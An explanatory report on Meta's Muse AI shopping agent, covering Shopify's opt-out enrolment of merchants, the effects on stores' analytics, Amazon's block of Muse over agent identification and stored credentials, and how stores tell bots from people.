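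According to Purva, merchants' Google Analytics and custom browser pixels, small pieces of code that record what visitors do on a site, don't run in direct checkout. Shopify instead sends the merchant's systems a signal when a checkout starts and another when it finishes. The merchant learns who bought the shoes but much less about how that person came to choose them, so "full ownership" overstates what the merchant gets.

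### Shopify's own limits on automated buyers

Shopify does not welcome every agent that visits its merchants' websites. PPC Land reports that Shopify has put warnings to automated visitors in merchants' robots.txt files, short text files in which a website's operator states what automated visitors may do. Compliance is voluntary, and the files can't block software that ignores them. Shopify chose these warnings over comprehensive blocking and combined them with a policy that "buy-for-me" agents must include human review.

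Muse's approval card probably satisfies that policy if the shopper sees the actual order and its total. A standing permission to reorder probably would not, because nobody would review the later orders. Shopify may be unable to check in either case, since the approval happens inside Meta's app.

Lütke's phrase "agent-ready by default" therefore applies mainly to agents that use Catalog and UCP, which Shopify enables for its merchants by default. Shopify wants agents to use these interfaces, and it gives a warning and sets a condition for agents that instead read the store's pages and type in a card number. It has good practical reasons to prefer its interfaces, which give agents more reliable prices and give merchants a switch to turn them off. They also keep Shopify involved in the sale, from which it earns fees.

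Stripe takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that online shopping developed around people who browse, compare prices and enter card details, and that agents need "to navigate the internet as people do". Link's single-use card reflects this view by letting Muse pay at stores that have done nothing to prepare for agents. Both companies want Muse to be able to buy, but Stripe's card makes browser mode more useful, while Shopify wants agents to need that mode less.

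Shopify gave browser agents more access to its checkout by adding WebMCP. The agents still call functions that Shopify has defined, in keeping with its preference for structured interfaces.

It is less clear how open those interfaces are. In June, Shopify said that building on UCP and Catalog was now "open for any developer", which seems to conflict with the two approvals that Manil Uppal described. The two accounts could both be true if any developer can search the catalogue and build a shopping app, but only approved agents can complete a checkout.

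### Other companies that have joined Muse

PayPal followed Shopify within a day. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026) reported that PayPal announced the partnership on X on 22 September and said customers would be able to shop and pay with Muse at PayPal merchants worldwide. "Worldwide" presumably described the merchants, because Muse had launched only in the United States. Adams (2026), in *PayPal partners with Meta's Muse AI assistant*, linked the deal to PayPal's search for new ways to increase its payment volume.

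Shopify, Stripe and PayPal process payments for other businesses, so more sales through Muse mean more payments for them to process. Their support is weak evidence of whether shops want agents as customers. The decisions of retailers that sell their own goods are better evidence, and by late November at least two had connected to Muse.

MobileSyrup's *Loblaw is the first Canadian retailer to connect to Muse* (2026) reported on 18 November that Muse could help with grocery planning and food delivery from Loblaw, a supermarket group. Five days later, Bussey (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse can now shop for groceries through Gopuff* that Muse users could order groceries and household essentials from the delivery company Gopuff in the chat, with delivery in as little as 15 minutes. Groceries suit an agent fairly well because people buy many of the same things every week, and the wrong brand of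 pasta does little harm. A retailer of expensive or unusual goods might weigh the risks differently.

More companies can connect to Muse. According to Cross, Meta runs a programme in which outside software vendors build their own connectors, so Meta doesn't have to build them all.

A social media post also named Expedia and Instacart as partners, but neither company appears to have announced a connection to Muse. Instacart has announced one for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, though that doesn't show it has agreed to work with Muse. Claude can fill a basket from a recipe or weekly list, using current stock at nearby stores, and the customer can open the same basket in Instacart's app or website when ready to order.

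The large general retailers have said more about AI shopping than about Muse. Shopifreaks' *#248* reported that Etsy was among the first to support the checkout that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025, and that Walmart joined soon afterwards. Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, presented the deal as a step beyond the familiar search bar and long list of results.

OpenAI later scaled back Instant Checkout. Digiday quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was focusing on search and product discovery and moving the feature into Apps, the part of ChatGPT where other businesses offer their own services. The early deals show that Walmart and Etsy were willing to try selling through an AI assistant, but after this change they are weaker evidence that either company wants an assistant to handle checkout today.

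Walmart, Target and Etsy also backed UCP when Google introduced it in January 2026. Their support makes it technically easier to connect to Muse, but none of the three appears to have announced a connection. eBay doesn't appear to have taken a public position on Muse, and The Paypers does not name it among UCP's supporters. Retailers that support UCP don't necessarily support Muse. Amazon joined the protocol's technical council in April, on the same day as Meta, but blocked Muse five months later.

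## The case for shutting Muse out: Amazon

On the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, people who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon.com began seeing a pop-up that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and reminded them that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions. Bishop (2026) reported the block late that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, on the technology site GeekWire.

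Amazon had already asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had refused. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) refers to "requests", so Amazon may have asked more than once. Amazon says Meta gave it no warning, so the whole exchange probably took place within Muse's first twelve days.

Amazon had few other rules to cite. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that a robots.txt file lists automated visitors by name, and Muse had no name of its own for Amazon to list. The federal law against hacking had also become less useful to Amazon. In August, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an appeals court lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon's store. That left Amazon's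 contract with its customers, so Amazon used the pop-up to tell shoppers, not Meta, that they were breaking the rules.

### Amazon's statement

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg in an email that apps that offer to shop for people at other companies' stores should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Hendrickson said food delivery apps have the same obligations to restaurants, as do online travel agencies to airlines.

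Meta could meet the demand for openness without respecting a store's decision not to participate. Muse could identify itself every time it opened an Amazon page, and Amazon could still refuse to serve it. Respecting that refusal would mean staying away, however well the agent behaved. Most of Amazon's detailed complaints are about openness and safety, but it asked Meta to remove its store altogether.

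The comparison with delivery apps is fairly good on one point. A restaurant usually knows which app sent an order, and the two normally have an agreement about who refunds the customer if the food is wrong. Amazon has no such agreement with Meta. But a delivery app also runs its own marketplace, where it lists many restaurants and takes the orders itself. Muse uses the shopper's existing Amazon account to place an order the shopper could have placed alone. The comparison with a friend sent shopping fits that part better.

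### What Amazon says is wrong with Muse

Amazon's most practical complaint, which it made to GeekWire, is that Muse does not identify itself while it browses. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Muse does not disclose that it is an agent or which company runs it. Meta could presumably fix this with a small software change.

Amazon's complaint that Meta never told it Muse would access the store is weaker. A warning would have been courteous and given Amazon's fraud and customer-service teams time to prepare. But browser makers don't notify every shop their users might visit, and the lack of notice stopped mattering once Amazon found out and asked Meta to leave. By 20 September the two companies disagreed about Meta's refusal, which advance notice would not have prevented.

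Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", and TechSpot sees a partial contradiction. Both statements can be true, because Meta's credential store hides the password from the agent, while Amazon objects to Meta storing it at all. An Amazon login gives access to a person's order history, saved addresses and saved cards, so Amazon has some reason to care where copies of it are kept, even if the AI model never reads them.

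According to Constantin, Amazon told Business Insider that Muse also scrapes account data. How serious this is depends on what Muse collects. An agent has to read the order page to tell its user when a parcel will arrive, and few people would object to that. Copying several years of purchases into Muse's memory would be more serious. In its reported statements, Amazon doesn't say which it observed.

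Finally, Amazon argues that agents make shopping worse because they bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products chosen without using their shopping history. This is its weakest argument for a block. A shopper who dislikes Muse's suggestions can stop using Muse, and Muse has its own record of what the shopper likes. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a better version of the argument in 2025, when he said many shopping agents gave inaccurate prices, delivery times and stock levels. A customer whose parcel arrives later than the agent said it would will probably complain to Amazon, not to the agent's maker. Structured data like Shopify's would probably prevent some of these errors, but Amazon does not appear to have offered Muse any.

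### Why a store needs to know who is buying

Suppose Amazon receives an order for $900 worth of headphones at three in the morning, sent from a computer in a data centre, for delivery to an address the customer's account has never used. Retailers commonly treat such signs as evidence of a stolen password. But the same signs could come from a customer who asked Muse at bedtime to buy a wedding present, because Muse runs in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the app closes.

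If Amazon can't tell the two apart, it has to either let such orders through, which helps thieves avoid detection, or block them and annoy customers who have done nothing wrong. If Muse identified itself, Amazon could write a rule for it, such as a spending limit for new addresses or a confirmation sent to the customer's phone.

Wrong orders raise a similar problem. If Muse picks size 9 for a shopper who wears size 10, Amazon handles the complaint and may pay for the return. One such order costs little, but Muse's orders aren't labeled, so Amazon can't tell whether they are returned more often than others. Without a contract, it also can't ask Meta to share the cost or correct the fault. The approval card helps only if the shopper notices the mistake. Disputes are harder to resolve, because a customer who says "I never ordered this" may be a victim of fraud or may have pressed Allow without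 reading, and Amazon can't see the Muse activity log that would settle it.

Unrecognised agents cause problems for a store's advertising even when they buy nothing. RetailWire quotes Amazon's complaint against Perplexity, in which Amazon said it had to develop new ways to detect automated traffic because its advertisers "pay only for legitimate human impressions". A store that counted Muse's page views as human ones would overcharge its advertisers.

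Many people already shop with Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, that more than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and that the average purchase was above $200, according to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*. That would be roughly 2.5 million shoppers. If one in a hundred had one order go wrong, stores would have to sort out 25,000 orders worth about $5 million. Amazon could easily absorb its share, but a small chain with a thin margin might not be able to.

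This is a strong argument for requiring agents to identify themselves and for having a contract that settles who pays for their mistakes, but a weaker one for excluding an agent that would accept both. The pop-up shows that Amazon could recognise Muse at least often enough to block it, so Amazon could in principle have marked Muse's orders for extra checks and let them continue. But recognising an agent that doesn't identify itself involves guesswork, and Meta could break Amazon's detection with an update, perhaps without meaning to.

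### Meta's reply

Meta has said very little about the block. It did not answer questions from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire in September, and its statement about passwords predates the dispute. It does not appear to have publicly explained why Muse doesn't identify itself, which is surprising because that is the complaint it could resolve most easily.

Zuckerberg came closest to replying directly in remarks that Herrera reported on 29 October. "Obviously, not everyone wants to be an early adopter. That's fine," he said, adding that Meta would work with businesses on terms that made sense for them. He was treating Amazon as late to a new technology, but Amazon says it has made a decision and wants Meta to respect it. His offer is also more accommodating than Meta's conduct in September. If Meta was willing to work on a store's own terms, it could have started by removing Amazon from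 Muse when Amazon asked.

Meta could also point to Walmart and Best Buy. Herrera lists both, along with Shopify, among the partners that welcome Muse, but doesn't describe what they agreed to. Both sell many of the same goods as Amazon and face the same risks of fraud and returns. If they have let Muse in, those risks are probably manageable for a large store that has an arrangement with Meta. But that wouldn't settle whether a store without an arrangement should have to accept Muse.

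### Amazon's policy on outside agents since 2025

The block fits a policy Amazon had followed for more than a year. By the summer of 2025, Amazon was using its robots.txt file to block crawlers from Perplexity and Anthropic, as well as Google's browsing agent, Project Mariner. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported that Amazon added six more AI crawlers to the file in August, including one from Meta. Walmart and eBay had made no such changes. The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas, who spotted the new rules and later studied Muse's code, concluded that if AI shopping was the future, "Amazon wants to build it itself".

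In November 2025, Amazon blocked two more of OpenAI's crawlers, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025). It already barred the one that gathers training data for ChatGPT. The new block covered ChatGPT-User, which fetches a live page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. This was a significant step because a training crawler copies pages in bulk for its owner's benefit, while ChatGPT-User looks up a product because a particular person wants to buy it. Amazon also sued Perplexity that month, complaining that Perplexity's agent did not disclose when it was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In a statement about Perplexity, Amazon said that agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", the same words that Hendrickson used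 about Muse ten months later.

Amazon has not singled out Meta. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that Amazon was also working to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI. The headline calls this a plan, but Amazon may already have been doing it. The 2025 rules covered Google's Project Mariner, and in TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reviewer found that neither OpenAI's agent nor Google's could shop there.

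Yet Amazon has said throughout that it expects to work with outside agents. In autumn 2025 Jassy told analysts that the company was "having conversations" with outside agents and expected to "find ways to partner". In April 2026 Amazon joined the technical council of UCP, which Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) describes as the body that steers the standard. Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy* (2026) took this as a sign that Amazon might be changing course. That now looks premature, since the seat gives Amazon a say in how agents and stores communicate but doesn't commit it to taking orders from any agent. Even a company that intended to keep agents out for good might want the seat, if only to know what its competitors were building.

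Amazon's treatment of its sellers is better evidence that it will admit an outside AI system on the right terms. Three days after blocking Muse, Amazon gave the independent businesses that sell on its site a way to run their Amazon operations from Claude, according to *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026). *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, by Westmoreland (2026), who runs Amazon's services for sellers, describes the Claude version as a beta. Amazon built this connection itself, so it knows which AI system is connecting and decides what that system can do. Amazon also gives up little by offering the connection, because a seller who restocks through Claude doesn't skip any advertisements, while a shopper who buys through Muse does.

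### Amazon's own shopping agents

Amazon does not object to software that buys things. Its own Auto Buy feature automatically orders a product when its price drops, whereas Muse asks for approval before it pays. Amazon's main assistant, Alexa for Shopping, had more than 400 million users in the year to October 2026, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

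Jassy told analysts that month that Amazon expected to work with "horizontal agents", general assistants such as Muse that shop at many stores. But he expected Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent on Amazon, since it already has each customer's purchase history, address and payment details. He said few people were buying through outside agents because the experience was "still not great". That claim is hard to judge from what happens on Amazon, because the company had been blocking Muse for more than five weeks when he made it.

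Jassy also said that American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't. People planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help, so the figure doesn't show that the assistant causes the extra spending. It still suggests why Amazon would rather have customers use its own agent than Meta's.

### Buy for Me

How Amazon behaves when it sends its own agent to other companies' stores is the best test of its principle. In 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, a feature that lets shoppers ask Amazon to buy products for them from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon's app.

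One complaint about the feature is that it shows shoppers outdated product information. According to The Information, Amazon responded that retailers can opt out at any time and that the feature is an experiment meant to help sellers reach new customers.

Amazon's opt-out for retailers is a reasonable defence on one point. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store, and Meta refused. If Amazon does remove retailers that ask, its demand that agents respect a store's decision is consistent with its own conduct.

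The defence is weaker on other points. Amazon includes retailers first and lets them opt out afterwards, so a retailer may only learn of the arrangement when an order arrives or a customer complains. Amazon objects to the same kind of surprise when Meta causes it. Out-of-date product information is also close to what Jassy criticised in other companies' agents. And calling the feature an experiment doesn't help a shop that has to explain to a customer why the belt costs more than Amazon said.

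The Information reports that Amazon still sends agents to browse and buy on ordinary web pages, a method other companies mostly gave up after many sites blocked their agents. Muse's browser mode works in roughly the same way, and Amazon now blocks it on its own site.

Amazon could reply that Buy for Me differs from Muse in ways that matter to a store. For instance, it might identify itself when it orders, or it might not need the customer's password for the other shop. Amazon's reported answer mentions neither. On the available evidence, Amazon follows its rule about respecting stores' refusals but is much less careful about asking them first.

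Amazon's size makes the inconsistency matter more, because Amazon can turn away an AI agent with less risk than most of the shops that Buy for Me visits. It accounts for nearly 40% of online spending in the United States, according to Modern Retail, so it can refuse Muse and expect to keep most of its customers. A small brand that opts out of Buy for Me may lose sales it can't easily replace.

### Talks between Amazon and Meta

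Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on 25 November that the two companies had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store. Herrera's unnamed sources said the main issues were how Muse would handle Amazon's search results and its advertising. Amazon was also worried about the quality of the results Muse would show and about its relationship with its customers. Both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal, and it was unclear whether one was close. Amazon and Meta declined to comment.

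Most of these subjects differ from the ones Amazon raised in September. A sceptic could conclude that security was a pretext for protecting Amazon's income. Goswami (2026) had already suggested in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that retailers like Amazon want to keep shoppers' attention, which they can sell to advertisers.

But the topics of a negotiation are a poor guide to what worried each side at the start, because negotiators spend most of their time on what they can't agree about. An official connection would let Amazon recognise Muse and might remove the need for Meta to store Amazon passwords, so the two companies may have settled those problems easily. According to Herrera, they had still not agreed on how Muse would connect. Most likely, Amazon's security complaints were sincere, but fixing them would not have been enough to persuade it to admit Muse. Jassy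 said much the same at a conference in November, when he left open the possibility of admitting outside agents that offered a "fair exchange of value".

Neither Amazon nor Meta appears to have sued the other over Muse since the block, though Amazon moved quickly against Perplexity. Constantin notes that the two are business partners, which may have made both more cautious. There are also no reports that Meta has since removed Amazon from Muse or made the agent identify itself on Amazon. The talks continued as Amazon prepared for Black Friday, with the block still in place.

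## How Shopify merchants were enrolled by default

Shopify merchants who did nothing on 8 September 2026 probably began sharing their products with Meta that day. Every eligible store has a dashboard setting, "Allow Shopify to manage for me", which is on by default. While it is on, Shopify decides which AI channels can show and sell the store's products, so stores with the setting on were enrolled when Shopify added Meta, as Manic reported in October.

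### What the setting switches on

According to Bily's *Shopify AI channels*, a software vendor's guide to Shopify's documentation, the setting activates the available channels, turns on direct checkout where a channel supports it, and enrols the store in any channel that Shopify adds later. Merchants were enrolled in Meta's channel through this last permission. A merchant who looked at the dashboard in June and was happy to see ChatGPT and Copilot there had also agreed, perhaps without noticing, to any channels added later.

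Shopify's own pages confirm the part about products. Shopify tells merchants in its Help Center that products enter Shopify Catalog automatically if they meet its requirements, and its changelog for 11 May described merchants' products as "automatically accessible" to AI channels. Neither page covers Meta or the default for direct checkout. The evidence on those points is second-hand but consistent. Purva and Bily both report that direct checkout is on by default, and Fudge's *Shopify Updates August 2026* (2026), a vendor's digest for merchants, notes that Meta joined with product sharing on by default.

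On launch day, the default probably only allowed product data to be shared, because Meta still described Shop Pay as "coming soon". Merchants with the default on had in effect agreed to a checkout that Meta could start using later.

### From the January notice to Meta's arrival

Shopify began enrolling merchants by default nearly eight months before Muse launched. On 12 January 2026 it told them that from 26 January shoppers could buy their products directly in channels including ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's AI Mode. *Sellers Look to Opt Out of Agentic Checkout* (Steiner, 2026) reported that some sellers scrambled to find out whether they could refuse. They had two weeks' notice, but it isn't clear that they could opt out in that time. Aeolidia, an agency that works with small brands, told readers that the opt-out setting would become available only once the channel launched.

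Default activation may also have come later than January for many stores. Noriega (2026), in *Shopify's New Rules for AI Shoppers (May 2026)*, dates it to late March and says some merchants received orders through ChatGPT before they knew the channel was live. Noriega names none of these merchants, and the article advertises a paid audit of AI settings. The account is still plausible, because the notice was ten weeks old by late March.

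According to Noriega, Shopify's revised terms, which took effect on 25 May, let AI companies do more with merchants' product data to improve how they find, rank and recommend products. Shopify gave its usual reason, that its own data is better than what AI services scrape from the web.

When the setting took its present form is less clear. The earliest dated record of its name is in a thread on Shopify's developer forum, *productUpdate fails for bundle products when store has agentic storefronts enabled*. One developer there posted a failed request whose identifier ends in a timestamp for 28 May 2026. The setting may have arrived with the new dashboard page on 11 May. By the summer, Ecommerce Badassery's *Shopify Editions* (2026), a guide for online sellers, described it as on by default.

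Shopify added Meta's terms to its Agentic Storefronts terms two months before Muse arrived. The version dated 25 May lists additional terms from Google and Microsoft. The version dated 7 July also lists an addendum to Meta's seller agreement, and the rest of the document appears unchanged. A merchant who compared the two could have worked out that Meta was coming, but hardly anyone reads terms of service that closely, and neither version mentions Muse.

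Shopify took the same approach on 28 September, when it opened checkout to browser agents for every online store. McSaveney notes that the documentation describes no way to turn this off. In October, *Shopify Moves AI Agent Knowledge Base Into Merchant Admin* (Southern, 2026) reported that Shopify also publishes stores' policies and contact details to AI agents by default.

### What a merchant can change

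The controls are in the dashboard under Sales channels, on the Agentic page. Noriega's guide, from about the time that page appeared, directs merchants to Settings instead. To control each channel separately, a merchant must first turn off "Allow Shopify to manage for me". A merchant who objects only to Meta therefore also has to take over the settings for ChatGPT, Copilot and Google.

For Meta, the merchant can then set catalog access and direct checkout separately. Take a pottery that sells a $45 mug.

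If the pottery leaves both on, Muse can find the mug in the catalogue and the shopper can buy it without leaving the app. The pottery does no extra work, but it gives up some control over the checkout. Under Shopify's terms, Meta may replace the store's branding with its own, and the store's delivery options, payment methods and marketing sign-up box may not carry over. These terms limit Shopify's promise that agents using UCP will follow a merchant's own checkout rules. If the pottery depends on a special delivery option for fragile goods, the terms make it responsible for noticing that the option is missing and switching Meta off.

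With catalog access on and direct checkout off, Muse can still recommend the mug but sends the shopper to the pottery's website to pay. The pottery keeps its own checkout and its usual analytics. Some shoppers will give up at the extra step, and neither Meta nor Shopify appears to have published how many. Noriega also writes that several AI platforms have signalled they may recommend such merchants less often, but doesn't name the platforms. Fewer recommendations would make turning off direct checkout much more costly.

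Turning both off takes the pottery out of Meta's channel, but Bily reports that Shopify can take up to seven days to stop sharing the data. The mug stays in Shopify Catalog, which Shopify uses for other purposes such as its own Shop app. According to the Help Center page, "You can't opt out of Shopify Catalog itself." Muse could also still find the mug on the open web and try to buy it in browser mode.

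Bily notes that Meta, like Google's AI Mode and Gemini, can take product data from an existing Shopify sales channel instead of the catalogue. For Meta this is presumably the Facebook and Instagram channel, which merchants need for shoppable advertisements. A pottery that advertises on Instagram should probably check that channel too before assuming that Meta no longer receives its product data.

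### Which sales the default leaves out

Meta's direct checkout is open only to shoppers in the United States and excludes subscriptions, bundles, customisable products and business-only products, but Purva does not describe these as limits on discovery. A candle maker that left the default on could therefore sell a single candle inside Muse but not a gift set built as a bundle. Muse might still show the gift set and link to the candle maker's website. A shopper in Britain, where Muse has since launched, might also find the candle but would have to pay for it on the store's own site, unless Shopify has widened the checkout since September.

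Some stores don't qualify. In the spring, according to Noriega, a store had to publish its terms of service, privacy policy and return policy, let people buy without an account, and be based in the United States. For the Meta channel, according to Purva, a merchant has to sell in the United States but doesn't have to be based there. Shopify may have relaxed the location rule, or Meta's channel may have a looser one. Shopify reserves sole discretion over eligibility.

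The company that started the forum thread makes an app for selling bundles. In May, it found that merchants who had left the setting on could no longer save or activate them. Shopify's system was trying to publish each bundle to Copilot, which doesn't support bundles and which the merchants had never asked to sell through. Instead of just leaving the bundle out of Copilot, the system rejected the whole update.

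A Shopify employee replied that this looked like "a possible issue on our end" and suggested turning off direct checkout for Copilot, which affected all of a store's products. Shopify's first fix didn't cover every case, and developers kept reporting the error until it apparently stopped. There is no sign that Meta's channel caused the same fault, but the episode suggests that merchants may not be able to safely ignore a channel they don't use.

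### What happens to the store's figures

Google Analytics and custom pixels rely on code in the shopper's browser, which doesn't run in Meta's direct checkout, so for those orders a store depends on the events that Shopify's servers send instead. Suppose a store takes 1,000 orders in a month and that shoppers place 40 of them inside Muse. The other 960 come from 48,000 visits to the store's website. Muse sent 1,000 of those visits by link, and 20 of them ended in an order. If the browser code catches every sale on the website, the store's reports would look like this:

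| Report | What it counts | Orders shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify's order list | Every order, with the 40 from Muse marked as Meta | 1,000 |
| Google Analytics in the browser, or a custom pixel | Orders on the website | 960 |
| Server events from Meta's direct checkout | Checkouts completed inside Muse | 40 |
| Shopify's report on the Meta channel | The 40 orders inside Muse and the 20 that followed a link | 60 |

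All four are accurate for what they count, but a merchant can easily misread them. The channel report shows 60 orders and 1,000 visits, but only 20 of the orders came from those visits. The other 40 involved no visit. The conversion rate is therefore 2%, the same as the website's. A merchant who divides 60 by 1,000 gets 6% and may conclude that Muse sends customers who are unusually likely to buy. Shopify's report has a separate figure for online-store conversion, which should be 2%.

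The merchant can't calculate a comparable rate for the 40 orders, because it doesn't know how many people saw the product in Muse. The rate would be one in ten if Muse showed the product to 400 people, but one in a thousand if it showed it to 40,000. The server events would help a little, because they would show how many people started a checkout and gave up.

Sales through Muse can also lower the website's conversion rate when nothing is wrong with the site. If the 40 Muse customers had each visited the site once and bought there, the store would have had 1,000 orders from 48,040 visits, a conversion rate of 2.08%. Because they bought through Muse, the rate is 2.00%. A merchant who had just redesigned the product pages might blame the redesign. Advertising can also seem less effective than it is. If someone clicks a Google advertisement on Monday and buys through Muse on Tuesday, Google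 Analytics shows a visitor who bought nothing.

In practice, tracking in the browser misses 10–20% of Shopify revenue because shoppers use ad blockers or close the page too early, according to Shopifreaks' *Google Analytics will auto-pull Shopify purchase data server-to-server starting July* (2026). If orders go missing at the same rate, Google Analytics would show between 768 and 864 of the 960 website orders. Because that gap is much larger than 40, a merchant couldn't detect Muse's orders by comparing the two totals.

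Since July, Shopify's servers have also sent purchase data directly to Google Analytics for stores with the Google & YouTube app, another change that applies unless the merchant opts out. It is unclear whether this data includes orders from Meta's direct checkout. If it does, Google Analytics could show all 1,000 purchases against 48,000 visits, making the website's conversion rate look slightly higher than it is. The safest method is to take the Meta orders from Shopify's order list and exclude those without a website visit from any conversion rate.

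### The argument over opting out

The default most helps merchants who have no time to think about AI channels. A potter who works alone may never open the Agentic page. Under an opt-in system, the potter's mugs would be missing from Muse, while larger competitors with marketing staff would appear there. Shopify presents the default as a benefit. In its June announcements, it promised to get products into AI channels "automatically", and on its page about the new dashboard, Shopify (2026) told merchants, "You decide where you show up".

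Steiner asked Shopify in January why it had chosen opt-out over opt-in. "Merchants are automatically enabled to sell in AI chats following an opt-out period," a spokesperson replied, adding that they had "full control over where they sell". The spokesperson described the policy but gave no reason for it. Merchants can also use that control only if they know they have been enrolled.

At least one merchant was unsure whether their store had been enrolled. On Shopify's community forum, francesg wrote in *Shopify Agentic Storefronts* that "from what I've gathered" the store was automatically available to AI services, and asked how to confirm it. An employee of SearchPie, not Shopify, answered. A single post can't show how common this uncertainty was. Manic asserted in *Your Website Just Became Optional?* that most merchants hadn't read the January notice, which seems likely enough, although the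 article gives no figure.

Other merchants knew and objected. A seller of "anti-AI" art wrote on the social network Bluesky, in a post that Steiner quotes, "There should be a way to turn this off by January 26th." In a forum post, *AI Opt-Out/Disable Feature Request*, another artist wrote of feeling "betrayed" after finding no way to keep products out of ChatGPT except by unlisting them. A merchant can now cut off a single channel, so that is no longer true, and may never have been. But the artist mainly feared that AI companies would use the pictures to generate images, and the controls help much less with that because, as another user replied, no switch in Shopify can stop AI companies from crawling a public website. Shopify does not appear to have answered the artist.

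The terms give artists some reason to worry. They let Shopify pass its licence to a merchant's material on to its AI partners, for use "in connection with their platforms, systems, and services". That wording neither mentions training AI models nor rules it out. The licence also survives if the merchant leaves, along with any rights Shopify has already passed on. A lawyer might read these clauses more narrowly than an artist would. Even so, "you can leave at any time" is a weaker assurance for someone who sells prints than for someone who sells mugs, because switching a channel off stops future sharing but doesn't clearly end Meta's rights to what it already has.

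Under the terms, merchants who take no action and continue to participate after Shopify adds a channel agree to that channel's own terms. A merchant with the default on therefore has an agreement with Meta that it may never have seen. Shopify is not a party to that agreement and disclaims responsibility for what Meta does. Shopify may also give Meta the merchant's name and business contact details, and the customer information needed to complete an order.

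Some of the objections go too far, because the default is easy enough to defend for product discovery. These merchants had already chosen Shopify to help them sell, and Aeolidia points out that they can opt out in their own settings, whereas shops had to email a support address to opt out of Amazon's Buy for Me. Most shops also give away little by sharing product titles and prices, which are already on their public websites.

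Direct checkout differs from product sharing because it brings in Meta's seller terms, changes what the customer sees at checkout and leaves gaps in the store's analytics. Shopify could share products by default but ask merchants before turning on direct checkout. Small merchants would still get most of the reach, though fewer shoppers would probably finish their purchases, at least until merchants responded.

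Enrolling merchants by default in future channels is the hardest part to justify. A merchant can't judge a channel that doesn't exist yet, and may feel differently about Meta, which sells advertising to the merchant's competitors, than about Microsoft. Shopify gave two weeks' notice in January, but none of the coverage mentions a similar period before Meta joined. A short notice period for each new channel would resolve much of the complaint, but it would also mean telling merchants about a partner's product before its launch, which Meta may not have wanted.

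In the January article, Manic saw "no clean answer" for merchants, who risk being invisible if they opt out and lose some control over their brand if they stay. Manic thought the worst option was to accept the default without making a choice. That is sound advice for merchants, but it also counts against Shopify's policy, which for many stores relies on the merchant not choosing.

Shopify does not appear to have published how many merchants have turned the setting off, or how many have ever opened the Agentic page. The second figure would matter more, because a low opt-out rate would be fairly good evidence that merchants agreed with the setting if most had seen the page, but almost no evidence if they had never seen it.

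## Can stores recognise the agent, and are shoppers' credentials safe?

Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself to stores and that it keeps customers' passwords. These are separate problems, since an agent could have either one without the other, but *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* (Fielding, 2026) summarised Amazon's position as a single claim that Muse is a safety risk. Meta's promise that Muse cannot see passwords answers only part of the complaint about credentials and none of the complaint about identification. Amazon is probably right that Muse doesn't identify itself. Whether Muse endangers credentials is harder to judge, though the evidence has become less favourable to Meta since September.

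### How a store tells a person from a bot

A store's simplest clue is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot making each page request. On its web page about its crawler, Amazonbot, Amazon publishes a string that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser's, with "Amazonbot/0.1" in the middle. A website owner who doesn't want the crawler can look for that name. In a 2026 version of the page, Amazon lists two more bots, Amzn-SearchBot and Amzn-User, and says owners can control each one separately.

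The string proves little by itself, because software can send any text its maker chooses. A scraper (a bot that copies pages in bulk) can send Amazonbot's name, and a shopping agent can send Chrome's. Amazon publishes the network addresses that Amazonbot uses, so a website can check whether a visitor using that name is genuine.

When a visitor gives no useful name, the store can still look up who owns its network address. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so its requests probably come from a data centre, whereas most people shop over a home or mobile connection. But some people use a VPN for work or privacy, which can make them appear to come from a data centre too. A store that blocked all data-centre addresses would lose some of these customers.

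Behaviour is the other common clue that a visitor is automated. A simple bot may fill in ten fields in a second or open hundreds of pages without moving the mouse. But a password manager also fills in forms instantly, and a blind shopper using a screen reader may never touch a mouse. An AI agent that pauses to interpret each page can look more human than an older script. Stores usually combine several clues into a score, which is sometimes wrong.

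### How Muse presents itself

In September, Muse had no user-agent name for a store to block, as Manic noted. Meta does not appear to have published one since, or the network addresses that Muse's browser uses.

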